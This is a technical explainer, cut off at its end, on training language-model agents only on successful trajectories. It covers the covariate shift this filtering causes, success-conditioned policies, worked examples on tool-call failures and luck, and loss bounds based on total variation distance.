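# Covariate shift from training AI agents only on successful trajectories

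## How agents are trained on successful trajectories

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, issuing commands or calling tools and receiving the results as text. Developers commonly train the model by recording many attempts at a set of tasks, discarding the failed attempts, and teaching it to reproduce the actions in the rest. This works well enough to have become a standard stage of agent training. But discarding the failures also removes much of the record of broken tools, wrong guesses and dead ends, all of which an agent encounters in use. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch covariate shift, where inputs occur in different proportions at test time than in training, while the right response to each input stays the same.

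### One lookup, step by step

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a short example in their study of tool-using agents in changing environments. They built a simulated map service from data on places in Beijing and replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings so that a model cannot answer from memory. The agent has twelve tools, most of which take one piece of information about a place and return another. A user asks for the location of the place with the phone number 00001433. No tool returns a location from a phone number, so the agent has to use the number to find the name, then the name to find the location.

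| Step | History (input to the model) | Action (output of the model) | Observation (reply of the environment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool descriptions and the request | Call `caller_id_lookup` with the phone number | The name of the place |
| 2 | All of the above, plus the first call and the name | Remark that no direct tool exists; call `search_map_coordinates` with the name | 116.445179, 39.953269 |
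| 3 | All of the above, plus the second call and the coordinates | Give the coordinates as the final answer | None: the attempt ends |

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, from the request to the final answer. The history at step $t$ is everything in the trajectory before action $a_t$, $h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$, where $q$ is the request, $a$ an action and $o$ an observation. The policy $\pi(a \mid h)$, here the language model, gives the probability of each next action for a given history. The history contains the model's own earlier output as well as the tool replies, so a strange remark the model makes at step 2 becomes part of its input at step 3.

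Suppose two other attempts are made at the same request. One passes the phone number to `search_map_coordinates`, gets an error, and then finds the proper route. The other makes up a pair of coordinates. A check on the final answer keeps the attempt that recovered, including the error, and rejects the one with made-up coordinates.

### From attempts to a loss function

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which *FailForge* (2026) also calls "filtered behavior cloning", turns such attempts into training data. A developer first runs a policy, called the behavior policy, several times on each task, since a model that fails once may succeed on the next try. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the model Qwen3.8-Max three times on each of 3,000 tasks that required an agent to rebuild a piece of scientific software from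 examples of its inputs and outputs.

The next step is to check the outcome. Li and colleagues required the rebuilt program to match the original on inputs that the agent had never received. In software engineering, the check is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that each test one behavior of the code. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of the new feature with the project's older tests and assigns a reward of 1 only if every test passes. *SWE-World* (2026) uses a surrogate evaluation of the result instead of running the tests.

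The success filter then removes every trajectory that did not pass. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it kept 1,422 of a possible 9,000 trajectories, from 838 tasks. The other 2,162 tasks (72 percent) contributed nothing to the training set, so the filter changes the mix of tasks as well as the mix of attempts. Some developers filter more strictly. For example, the pipeline in *SWE-World* also discards any trajectory with invalid tool use, a timeout or too many turns. Such a rule would remove even the attempt that recovered from its bad map call.

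The remaining text comes from two sources, the model and the environment. The training code feeds all of it in as input but sets the loss to zero on the environment's tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes this masking as routine. The agent has to learn which call to make, but it doesn't need to predict the map service's replies because the service will supply them. Masking also saves computation because one pass over a trajectory trains the model on all of its actions, as *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains.

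The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training of the model to predict the recorded actions. It minimises the negative log-likelihood of those actions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in D^{+}} \sum_{t} \sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid h_t, a_{t,<j})$$

Here $D^{+}$ is the set of trajectories that passed the filter, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the action at step $t$. The innermost sum is the log-probability of the whole action, so each step adds $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ to the loss. If the model gives the three actions of the phone-number lookup probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99, the trajectory adds 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.01 = 0.81. The second step, where the agent has to work out the detour, accounts for nearly all of the resulting change to the weights.

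The loss sums only over histories that occur in $D^{+}$, so the model's behavior on any other history depends on its earlier training and on how well it generalises.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, identifies the policy that minimises this loss when data and model capacity are unlimited. It is the success-conditioned policy,

$$\pi_{+}(a \mid h) = P_{\pi_0}(a_t = a \mid h_t = h,\ \text{success}),$$

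where $\pi_0$ is the behavior policy. In words: of the successful attempts that passed through history $h$, take the share that continued with action $a$. RFT fits a model to those shares.

### Whose trajectories

The behavior policy may be a different model from the one being trained. The stronger model that supplies the trajectories is then called the expert (many papers say "teacher"), and the model that learns to imitate it is the student. Li and colleagues used Qwen3.8-Max as the expert and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B as the student. *CodeScout* (2026) describes RFT for software agents in these terms, says the expert is often a closed commercial model, and lists the widely used SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym projects as examples.

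The alternative is to sample attempts from the model that will be trained and keep the successful ones. These trajectories, or parts of them, are on-policy data. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a similar method, which samples four answers per question from a version of the model already trained with reinforcement learning, keeps the correct ones, and retrains an earlier checkpoint on them.

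Filtering does a different job in the two cases. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a test in which the model GLM-4.6 trained on its own trajectories. Its average score over five benchmarks was 0.405 beforehand, fell to 0.205 after training on the unfiltered trajectories, and came to 0.421 after training on the filtered ones. Without the filter, then, the model had nothing to gain from its own attempts and a good deal to lose. With an expert the picture changes. Slinko and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter student and measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The student resolved 7.0 percent of the issues before training, 28.5 percent after training on successes and failures together, and 30.9 percent after training on successes alone. Imitation of the expert accounts for most of that gain and the filter for 2.4 points. (The filtered set was also half the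 size of the unfiltered one, so the comparison does not isolate the filter perfectly.)

On-policy data can do harm even after filtering. Lauffer and colleagues found that some successful trajectories from open-source students contain long loops, mostly of reading the same files piece by piece, and that training on these trajectories reinforces the looping. They removed any trajectory with the same action three times in a row or twenty file-reading commands in a row.

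### Why developers use it

Although it criticizes the wider family of methods, *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) attributes their appeal to simplicity, strong performance and closeness to supervised learning. A team that can already fine-tune a language model needs only a way to run attempts and a way to tell success from failure, and nobody has to grade individual steps. For Zhang and colleagues, whose tasks come from an automatic pipeline, the expert's success on a task also shows that the task is solvable.

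Sampling also takes modest compute. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) puts one pass of expert attempts over the SWE-Gym tasks at about 68 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new attempts throughout training, takes more. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes reinforcement learning as an expensive way to produce reasoning data at scale and gives this as the reason for using rejection sampling. But even four passes over SWE-Gym add examples only for tasks that the expert solves at least once, and they don't improve the quality of the individual steps.

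Russo proves that the exact success-conditioned policy succeeds at least as often as the behavior policy that produced the data. When the method fails, it barely changes the policy, which is an advantage over reinforcement-learning updates that can make a policy much worse. But the guarantee applies to the exact policy in an unchanged environment, so it doesn't cover a student that only approximates its expert or an agent whose tools have changed.

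The method is in current use, including at large scale. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected trajectories from the model Kimi K3 in three harnesses (the programs that connect a model to a computer), kept those with a reward of 1, and fine-tuned a base model on them to prepare it for reinforcement learning. A month later, Li and colleagues raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 47.94 to 53.56 percent, averaged over three training runs. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the training of command-line agents and finds that the available data are still concentrated on successful traces, with little coverage of failed installations, long repairs or changing environments. It calls the risk "clean-trace overfit". Not all training sets are filtered by success. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*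 (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) selects trajectories by the quality of the work and keeps some that ended in failure.

### Covariate shift and where it comes from

Let $P_{\text{train}}(h)$ be how often a history $h$ occurs in the training data, and $P_{\text{test}}(h)$ how often it occurs in use. Under covariate shift, these frequencies differ, but the right action for any given history stays the same. For example, an error message from `caller_id_lookup` may be rare in training and common in use, but the sensible reaction to it is the same in both.

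A change in the right response to the same input is a different problem from covariate shift, though the two are easy to confuse. One of the tools of Lv and colleagues returns half the price of a ticket, and in one of their tests they redefine such a tool to multiply by 0.1 and update its description. This is covariate shift, because the description is part of the history, so the agent faces an unfamiliar input whose right answer follows from reading it. Suppose instead that the factor changes but the description does not. If a user asks for the full price and the tool returns 50, the history is the same as before, but the right answer is now 500 instead of 100. Training on more varied histories would not help, because nothing in the input shows that the factor changed.

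For agents trained by RFT, the mismatch has three sources. One is the success filter. Russo warns against confusing the histories found in successful attempts with the histories that the success-conditioned policy will visit. Successful attempts depend partly on good actions and partly on luck, such as a server that happened to respond. A model can copy the actions but not the luck, so the mismatch arises even when the model trains on its own trajectories and the environment stays the same. If the environment is deterministic, the two sets of histories are the same for any single task, but the filter can still shift the mix of tasks, as it did when 72 percent of them dropped out.

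Imitating an expert also causes a mismatch, whether or not the trajectories are filtered. The student makes mistakes that the expert would not, and each mistake leads to a history that the expert's demonstrations don't cover. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the standard account, in which small errors accumulate until the learner is far from anything in the demonstrations. Language-model agents are especially prone to this because their outputs become part of their later inputs. In one software task that Lauffer and colleagues reproduce, the student spent its first 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. Demonstrations from an expert that finds the bug early would not show how to continue after such a long failed search.

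The environment can also change after training. Providers rename tools, change the format of replies and withdraw services, and users make new kinds of requests. Even a perfect copy of the expert, trained on unfiltered data, would then receive histories that the data did not contain. Lv and colleagues point out that such changes also affect later steps, because an unfamiliar reply stays in the history. In their tests, the changes made both agents trained by SFT and agents trained by reinforcement learning perform worse.

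A single benchmark score usually mixes these sources. Li and colleagues trained their student model on a filtered set of trajectories from a stronger model, on tasks of a different kind from those in Terminal-Bench 2. Its gain of 5.6 points is the net effect of what it learned and all of these mismatches. Measuring how much the filter contributes requires two training sets from the same behavior policy, equal in size and differing only in whether they include failures, and a test in the environment where both were collected.

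## What keeping only successes does to states and actions

The success filter changes how often each history appears in the training data and which actions follow it. Bayes' rule gives the exact size of both effects. When a history ends in an error, the actions in the kept data are better than those the behavior policy usually takes there, but the kept data contain fewer such histories.

### The two factors

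Suppose an attempt has reached history $h$, and the behavior policy $\pi_0$ will choose all the remaining actions. Let $V(h)$ be the probability that the attempt succeeds, and $Q(h,a)$ the same probability once the agent has taken action $a$. Let $\rho$ be the success rate over all attempts. In this notation, which Russo uses, the success-conditioned policy is

$$\pi_{+}(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid h)\,P(\text{success} \mid h, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid h)} = \pi_0(a \mid h)\,\frac{Q(h,a)}{V(h)}.$$

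An action with twice the average chance of success at its history therefore has twice its original share of the kept actions there.

For the histories, let $d(h)$ be the average number of times that $h$ occurs in an attempt, and $d^{+}(h)$ the average in a successful attempt. A fraction $V(h)$ of the visits to $h$ belong to attempts that succeed, against a fraction $\rho$ of all attempts, so

$$d^{+}(h) = \frac{V(h)}{\rho}\,d(h).$$

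Histories with poor prospects become rarer, in proportion to how poor the prospects are. (Applied to the opening request, the same factor favors easy tasks.)

### Five tool calls

A small example shows how the two factors interact. A task consists of five tool calls, and each fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does, perhaps because the service times out. After a failure, the agent takes a repairing action with probability $r$ and moves on to the next call; otherwise the task fails. The repair always works and does not count toward the five calls.

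An attempt gets past a given call with probability $0.9 + 0.1r$. Among attempts that get past it, the share that had to repair a failure is $0.1r/(0.9 + 0.1r)$, which is 5.3 percent for $r = 0.5$ and 1.1 percent for $r = 0.1$. The table gives the expected numbers for 1,000 attempts.

| | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 774 | 624 |
| Calls in all attempts | 4,524 | 4,177 |
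| Failed calls in all attempts | 452 (10%) | 418 (10%) |
| Failures that the agent repaired | 226 (50%) | 42 (10%) |
| Calls in the kept attempts | 3,869 | 3,120 |
| Failed calls in the kept attempts | 204 (5.3%) | 34 (1.1%) |
| Kept failures that the agent repaired | 204 (100%) | 34 (100%) |

In both columns, the right repair follows every failure in the kept data. A model that fits these data exactly will always repair, even if the agent that produced them repaired only one failure in ten. The filter therefore improves the action labels in histories that contain errors, but it also makes those histories rarer, especially when the agent is bad at repairing.

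The number of usable examples depends on the length of the task, although the share of failures among kept calls does not. With fifty calls instead of five and $r = 0.1$, fewer than 1 percent of attempts succeed. A thousand attempts then contain about 110 repairs, of which the filter keeps 5. It discards the rest, which were good actions, because the attempts failed later. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, trace this problem to the use of whole-trajectory outcomes. They construct a task in which the number of trajectories needed to learn the better action grows exponentially with the task's length, even though nothing in the environment is random. Methods that evaluate each step separately avoid the problem because they can combine good steps from different trajectories.

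Some pipelines remove error histories more directly. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains an agent for web research, checks each trajectory for invalid tool results and API errors as well as for a correct answer. In the example, a check that rejects every trajectory with a failed call would keep 590 of the 1,000 attempts, whatever the value of $r$, and none of them would contain a repair. Repeating the remaining trajectories does not replace what the filter removed. Li and colleagues draw training entries from their pool of successes so that one trajectory can enter the loss several times, and they note that this changes the trajectory's weight but adds no independent solution.

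### Why this is more than covariate shift

Selecting examples produces pure covariate shift only if the chance of selection depends on the input and not on the label. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) writes this condition as $P(\text{kept} \mid x, y) = P(\text{kept} \mid x)$. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a model that estimates a tumor's volume from a CT scan. Discarding noisy scans changes the mix of scans but not the relation between scan and volume. If the chance of keeping a scan depends on the tumor's volume, even among scans that look identical, that relation changes too.

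For an agent, the input is the history and the label is the action. The filter keeps an example with probability $Q(h,a)$, which depends on the action. In the example with $r = 0.5$, an attempt that repairs a failure of its first call has an 81 percent chance of entering the training set, and an attempt that does not repair it has none. Selection on outcome therefore breaks the condition. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes the result as an apparent conditional shift, in which hidden labels make the relation between input and label look different from what it is. The filter changes the mix of recorded actions, but not the environment or the right reaction to an error.

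The usual correction for covariate shift weights each example in inverse proportion to its input's chance of selection. Applied to the kept data, with weights proportional to $1/V(h)$, it would bring failures back to 10 percent of calls. But a repair would still follow every failure, because the weights depend only on the history and don't change how often each action follows it. This remaining distortion would be an error in a model trained on the tumor data, but here it is the improvement that developers want from the filter.

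### The optimization problem behind success conditioning

Russo shows that this change in the actions is the exact solution to a trust-region optimization problem, a familiar type in reinforcement learning. The advantage of an action, $A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h)$, is the amount by which it raises the chance of success above the average at that history. A new policy that favors actions with positive advantage should do better. But the estimate of how much better uses the histories that the old policy visits, so it becomes unreliable if the new policy behaves very differently. Trust-region methods therefore maximize the estimated gain under a limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one.

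The success-conditioned policy solves

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_h d(h) \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,A(h,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_h d^{+}(h)\,\chi^2_h(\pi, \pi_0) \le \sum_h d^{+}(h)\,I(h).$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2_h$ measures how far the policy has moved at history $h$. It is the average, over actions drawn from $\pi_0$, of the squared relative change in each action's probability, $(\pi(a \mid h)/\pi_0(a \mid h) - 1)^2$. The action-influence $I(h)$ measures how much the choice of action matters at $h$. It is the variance of $Q(h,a)$ over actions drawn from $\pi_0$, divided by $V(h)^2$. In most trust-region methods the developer sets the limit on movement by hand, but here the action-influence in the data determines it.

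At the solution, three quantities coincide at every history:

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_{+}(a \mid h)\,A(h,a)}{V(h)} = \chi^2_h(\pi_{+}, \pi_0) = I(h).$$

Since $Q = V + A$, the relative change in each action's probability is $A(h,a)/V(h)$, by the formula for $\pi_{+}$. Squaring this and averaging over $\pi_0$ gives the chi-squared divergence, which is also the action-influence because the advantages average to zero under $\pi_0$. The average advantage under $\pi_{+}$, divided by $V(h)$, equals the same quantity. So the relative gain from changing the policy at one history equals both the chi-squared divergence and the action-influence there.

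Russo illustrates the weak case with a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two options. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with 0.505, and the behavior policy picks each half the time. The better arm accounts for 50.5 percent of the successes, so the success-conditioned policy picks it with probability 0.505. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1 percent of the gap to the best policy. The action-influence is 0.0001, which equals the relative gain in success rate. If the procedure were repeated with fresh data each time, the policy would need about 230 rounds to choose the better arm 99 percent of the time.

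After an error in the five-call task, by contrast, success depends entirely on the next action. The action-influence is $(1-r)/r$, which is 1 for $r = 0.5$ and 9 for $r = 0.1$. Exact success conditioning raises the success rate of the whole task to 100 percent, from 77 percent when $r = 0.5$ and from 62 percent when $r = 0.1$. The policy gains the most and must change the most when the agent rarely repairs errors, but that gain of 38 percentage points depends on 34 recorded repairs in 3,120 calls.

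The method changes the policy conservatively even when the choice of action affects success. Since $Q(h,a)$ cannot exceed 1, no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of $1/V(h)$. At a history where half of all attempts succeed, for example, it can at most double. An action that $\pi_0$ never takes therefore keeps a probability of zero. The chi-squared limit is stricter about rare actions than a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy, a common choice in reinforcement learning. If $\pi_0$ takes an action once in 10,000 visits, a fixed chi-squared limit lets the new policy take it with a probability on the order of 0.01, compared with 0.1 under the Kullback–Leibler limit.

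This explains some results that look like failures. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice in which the good action almost always succeeds, but the behavior policy almost never takes it. If the good action succeeds 90 percent of the time, the bad action succeeds 10 percent of the time, and the behavior policy takes the good one 10 percent of the time, then conditioning on success yields a policy that takes each action half the time. This policy succeeds 50 percent of the time, which is far below the achievable 90 percent that Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare it with, but far above the behavior policy's 18 percent, the baseline in Russo's theorem.

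Reinforcement learning avoids the ceiling by collecting new data as it goes. Russo shows that taking a single gradient step on the successes and then sampling new attempts from the updated model is equivalent, up to the size of the step, to REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. RFT takes many steps on the same attempts, so it moves toward the fixed target $\pi_{+}$ and no further. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly argues that without negative examples, training favors staying close to the policy that produced the data, which limits progress until new data is sampled. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that fine-tuning on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective when rewards are sparse. They tighten the bound by adding importance weights to the loss and report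 that this can improve on plain fine-tuning.

The identity may also be useful in practice. A developer can estimate the chi-squared divergence by running the old and new models over the successful trajectories, without new attempts or labels. A value near zero would indicate that filtering offered little improvement. The calculation needs the full distribution over next actions at each history. Using only the recorded actions biases the estimate, because they come from successes. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in large-scale training, where the fitted model only approximates $\pi_{+}$.

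### When the guarantee applies

The identity explains why exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate in an unchanged environment. If the agent follows $\pi_{+}$ for one step at $h$ and then returns to $\pi_0$, its chance of success rises by $V(h)\,I(h)$, which is never negative. Following $\pi_{+}$ for a second step cannot undo the gain, because the same inequality holds at every history the agent might reach next. Repeating the argument for each later step extends the result to an agent that always follows $\pi_{+}$. The success rate stays the same if, at every history, all the actions $\pi_0$ might take are equally likely to lead to success, for instance if $\pi_0$ is deterministic.

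With finite data the model won't fit $\pi_{+}$ exactly, and Russo bounds the resulting loss in terms of the fitting error and the mismatch in histories. The argument also assumes that $\pi_0$ has some chance of success from every history. If $r = 0$ in the five-call task, no kept trajectory contains an error, so $\pi_{+}$ is undefined at histories that do. The theorem compares $\pi_{+}$ with the policy that generated the attempts. If that policy was an expert, the theorem implies that the success-conditioned expert does at least as well as the expert, but it doesn't establish whether a student does better than its earlier self.

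A change in the environment can reverse the result. Suppose that after a failed call the agent is equally likely to retry or switch to a backup service, and that only retrying works during data collection. The success rate is 77 percent, as before. The success-conditioned policy always retries, so it succeeds every time. If the service then changes so that only the backup works, the behavior policy still succeeds 77 percent of the time, but the success-conditioned policy fails after every error. It succeeds only when all five calls go through, which happens 59 percent of the time. The filter removed the switch to the backup, which was useless in the old environment but is necessary in the new one. More data from the old environment would not prevent this harm, because it does not come from a shortage of error histories.

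The last assumption is that the filter's definition of success matches what the developer cares about. Unit tests with gaps are only a proxy for correct code. Conditioning on passing the tests cannot lower the pass rate, but it can lower the share of correct programs if some incorrect programs pass.

### Luck

*Skill or Luck?* (2024) separates the agent's contribution to an outcome from the environment's by treating the environment's random draws as moves by an imaginary second player, called nature. A trajectory's return is then the average return from the starting point, plus the effect of the agent's actions (skill), plus the effect of nature's moves (luck).

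In the five-call task with $r = 0.5$, the average score is 0.77. An attempt without any failed call scores 1, and the whole difference is luck, because the agent never faced a choice. If the first call fails and the other four go through, the failure lowers the chance of success by 0.37, the repair raises it by 0.41, and the four good calls add the remaining 0.19. Of the kept attempts, 76 percent contain no failure, rising to 95 percent for $r = 0.1$. Most of the training set therefore reflects good luck, and only a small part shows the skill that the model has to learn.

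An exact copy of $\pi_{+}$ still encounters failures in 10 percent of its calls, because the service's failure rate has not changed. In its training data, only 5.3 percent of calls failed. For $r = 0.1$ the figure was 1.1 percent, so the copy encounters failures about nine times as often in use as in training. The recorded actions at each history follow $\pi_{+}$ by definition, so measured against this target, the remaining mismatch between training and use is entirely covariate shift.

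The mismatch disappears if the agent itself causes the failures. Suppose that a call fails only when the agent writes a malformed argument, which it does 10 percent of the time, and that the tool otherwise always responds in the same way. For $r = 0.5$, malformed calls make up 5.3 percent of calls in the kept data, the same error rate as before. But the model now learns to write malformed calls at that lower rate, so in use it meets errors at the same rate as in its training data. This is the deterministic case, and it includes ordinary text generation, where each new token is added to the text so far. An agent's tools are often not deterministic, since servers time out and search results change from one day to the next.

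Luck also slows learning about actions. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested agents that imitate high-scoring trajectories in games with random elements. One was a version of the puzzle game 2048 in which the agent scores 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The data came from a mixture of a trained player and random moves. An agent that imitated the successes won 57 percent of its games, whether it used all 5 million frames of data or only 5 percent of them. Another method reached 81 percent by sorting trajectories into groups that reveal nothing about the environment's random draws, then imitating the groups with a high average score. Because the outcome is binary, Russo's theorem suggests that the 57 percent is an incomplete improvement over the data, not a decline. Random play sometimes wins, and filtering for success keeps those wins along with the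 skilled ones.

Paster and colleagues also prove that imitation reproduces an outcome reliably if the environment's responses have the same distribution in the selected trajectories as in general. They also state the converse, but the five-call task is a counterexample. Calls fail at a different rate in its successful trajectories than in general, yet the exact imitator always succeeds because it repairs every failure. A policy trained on unrepresentative responses can therefore still be reliable if it has learned what to do after the bad ones.

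### Return thresholds

Many tasks produce a score instead of a pass or fail, so developers have to decide which scores count as success. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains agents to carry out machine-learning experiments, aims for 256 attempts per task and uses two rules to filter them. One discards attempts that score below a cutoff, measured in standard deviations from the task's average. The other keeps only attempts that beat a baseline.

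A cutoff can select for luck so strongly that the imitator does worse than the behavior policy. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added, one action always scores 0.9. The other scores 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The behavior policy picks each half the time, averaging 0.5. If only a score of 1 counts as success, every kept attempt used the second action, so the imitator always chooses it and averages 0.1.

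Paster and colleagues give a similar example with three actions, in which one always pays 1 and the other two are gambles. Imitating the trajectories that paid exactly 1 gives a policy with an average return of −0.17, because a third of the time it takes a gamble that loses on average. Their numbers imply that the imitator gets 1 in 83 percent of attempts, up from 50 percent for the behavior policy. So conditioning on a payment of 1 made that payment more frequent, but it ignored the size of the losses.

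Russo defines an alternative for scores between 0 and 1. Each trajectory counts as a success with probability equal to its score, so the success rate equals the average score and the guarantee still holds. In the choice between 0.9 and the gamble, the resulting policy takes the safe action 90 percent of the time and has an average score of 0.82.

A cutoff is a proxy for this faithful rule. At any one history, Russo shows, the ratio between the first-order gain from the proxy and the gain from the faithful rule is

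$$\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(h)}{I(h)}} \times \operatorname{Corr}\big(A(h,a),\,\tilde A(h,a)\big),$$

where the tilde marks quantities computed with the proxy. A cutoff helps if it separates the actions more sharply, and it hurts if its ranking of the actions departs from the true one. When the correlation is negative, so is the gain. A cutoff of 0.9 in the example above keeps every safe attempt and a tenth of the gambles, and the resulting average is 0.83, slightly better than the faithful rule.

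Russo finds the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 options. One option averages 0.9 with little variation, and the others average 0.5 with scores clustered near 0 and 1. Over a range of moderate to high cutoffs, the proxy beats the faithful rule by a wide margin. At still higher cutoffs, the volatile options pass more often than the reliable one, and the policy ends up worse than it started. The best cutoff therefore depends on how much the score varies for reasons outside the agent's control. For an agent that trains models, averaging several evaluations of each final result before applying the cutoff would remove some of that variation.

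### Imitating relabelled outcomes

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that imitating past successes can produce a policy worse than the one that generated the data, and that repeating the procedure can make the policy worse each time, which seems to contradict Russo's conclusion. They study methods for training agents to pursue many goals. After each attempt, the developer looks at what the agent achieved, relabels the attempt as a success at that goal, and trains the model to imitate it. For example, if an agent looking for a restaurant's location found its phone number instead, the attempt would become a demonstration of how to find a phone number.

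They show that this procedure amounts to two steps. It first pools the agent's actions under all goals, which averages the goal-specific policies into one. It then reweights the pooled actions by their chance of achieving the goal in question, as the success filter does. The reweighting always improves on the average policy, but the average policy may be much worse at a goal than the policy the agent already had for it.

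One of their test problems has three actions and three goals. Action 1 achieves the third goal with probability 0.3, action 3 achieves it with probability 0.4, and action 2 never does. Suppose the agent starts with a different action for each goal and uses action 3, the best choice, for the third, so its success rate there is 0.4. Pooling gives each action a share of one third, which lowers the success rate to 0.23. Reweighting then gives action 1 a probability of 3/7 and action 3 a probability of 4/7, which raises the success rate to 0.36, still below the original 0.4.

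The two papers agree once their different baselines are taken into account. Russo compares the new policy with the policy that generated the pool of data, and imitating successes never hurts relative to that baseline. Eysenbach and colleagues compare it with the agent's earlier policy for the same goal. They show that the conflict disappears when the agent pursues a single goal during data collection, because there is then nothing to average. They also say that repeating the exact procedure, with new data each round, leads to the best policy for that goal. Russo is more cautious because nothing in the method forces the agent to explore. Progress could stall if the policy stops trying an action it needs.

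The effect of the averaging depends on the data. A corrected method that divides out the average policy improved the median result by only 3 percent on existing robotics and navigation benchmarks. The improvement was 149 percent when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the actions in the data toward poor choices, and 62 percent when they skewed the goals. They suggest that the original benchmarks were accidentally easy because their data were close to uniform.

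Ordinary RFT for language-model agents avoids this problem even though it covers thousands of tasks. The request is part of the history, so the exact success-conditioned policy never averages over actions taken under different requests. The filter also discards failures instead of giving them a new goal. Rewriting the request to match what a failed attempt achieved would bring the averaging back.

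Eysenbach and colleagues treat discarding failed attempts as a special case of relabelling, in which those attempts are assigned a "failure" goal that nobody asks for. In a small grid-world experiment, they compared discarding with labelling every attempt as a success at some goal. Discarding gave better policies when data were plentiful but worse ones when data were scarce, because too few attempts remained to learn from.

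## Bounding test loss by total variation distance

A developer can measure a model's loss on successful trajectories held out of training. The loss in use may be higher, because the kept data contain too few failures. Domain adaptation, the part of learning theory that deals with differences between training and test data, provides a standard bound on the increase. If the loss lies between 0 and $B$, it rises by at most $B$ times the total variation distance between the distribution of the kept data and the distribution in use. In the five-call task, the loss of some models rises by exactly this amount. For real agents, whose histories are long texts, the bound is usually too loose to be useful.

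### The bound and its proof

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions $P$ and $P'$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025), a paper on learning logical formulas, states this definition together with an equivalent one for finite sets of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, P') = \max_E |P(E) - P'(E)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - P'(x)|.$$

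TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no outcome can occur under both. If someone sees a single trajectory that is equally likely to come from either distribution, their best possible guess about which one it came from is right with probability $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$.

Now let $\ell(x)$ be a model's loss on example $x$, with $0 \le \ell(x) \le B$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\ell] = \sum_x \big(P_{\text{test}}(x) - P_{\text{train}}(x)\big)\,\ell(x) \;\le\; B \sum_{x:\,P_{\text{test}}(x) > P_{\text{train}}(x)} \big(P_{\text{test}}(x) - P_{\text{train}}(x)\big) = B \cdot \mathrm{TV}.$$

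To get the inequality, we drop the terms where the test probability is smaller than the training probability, since those terms cannot be positive, and replace the loss in the remaining terms with its maximum. The last step holds because the two distributions differ most on the event made up of the examples that are more common at test time.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) applies the result to the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before an answer. Its bound has $2B$ in place of $B$ because the proof uses an inequality for functions between $-B$ and $B$. A loss between 0 and $B$ covers only half that range, so the factor of 2 is unnecessary. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the tighter bound for success rates, where $B = 1$.

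The chain-of-thought theorem also includes a sampling term, because a developer can only estimate the training loss from a finite number of examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over $n$ independent examples underestimates the true training loss by more than $B\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. For 1,422 trajectories and 95 percent confidence, this is about $0.03B$. The inequality requires that the model be chosen without looking at those examples, which is why the estimate uses held-out successes. More data from the same source shrinks the sampling term but does not change the TV term.

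The proof holds however the training data were produced, so it covers success-filtered data if the loss is bounded and the same loss function applies in training and in use. $P_{\text{train}}$ is then the distribution of the kept trajectories. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding verbal argument that histories drawn only from successful executions confine the model to a narrow region without error states or ambiguous feedback.

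Two recent theorems about language-model agents cover training data that is related to successful trajectories but different from them. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) uses TV in a bound for web agents trained on their own failed attempts with a teacher's corrections. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the difference between an agent and an expert when the agent trains on attempts relabelled with the goals they happened to achieve.

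### A policy's own trajectories before and after filtering

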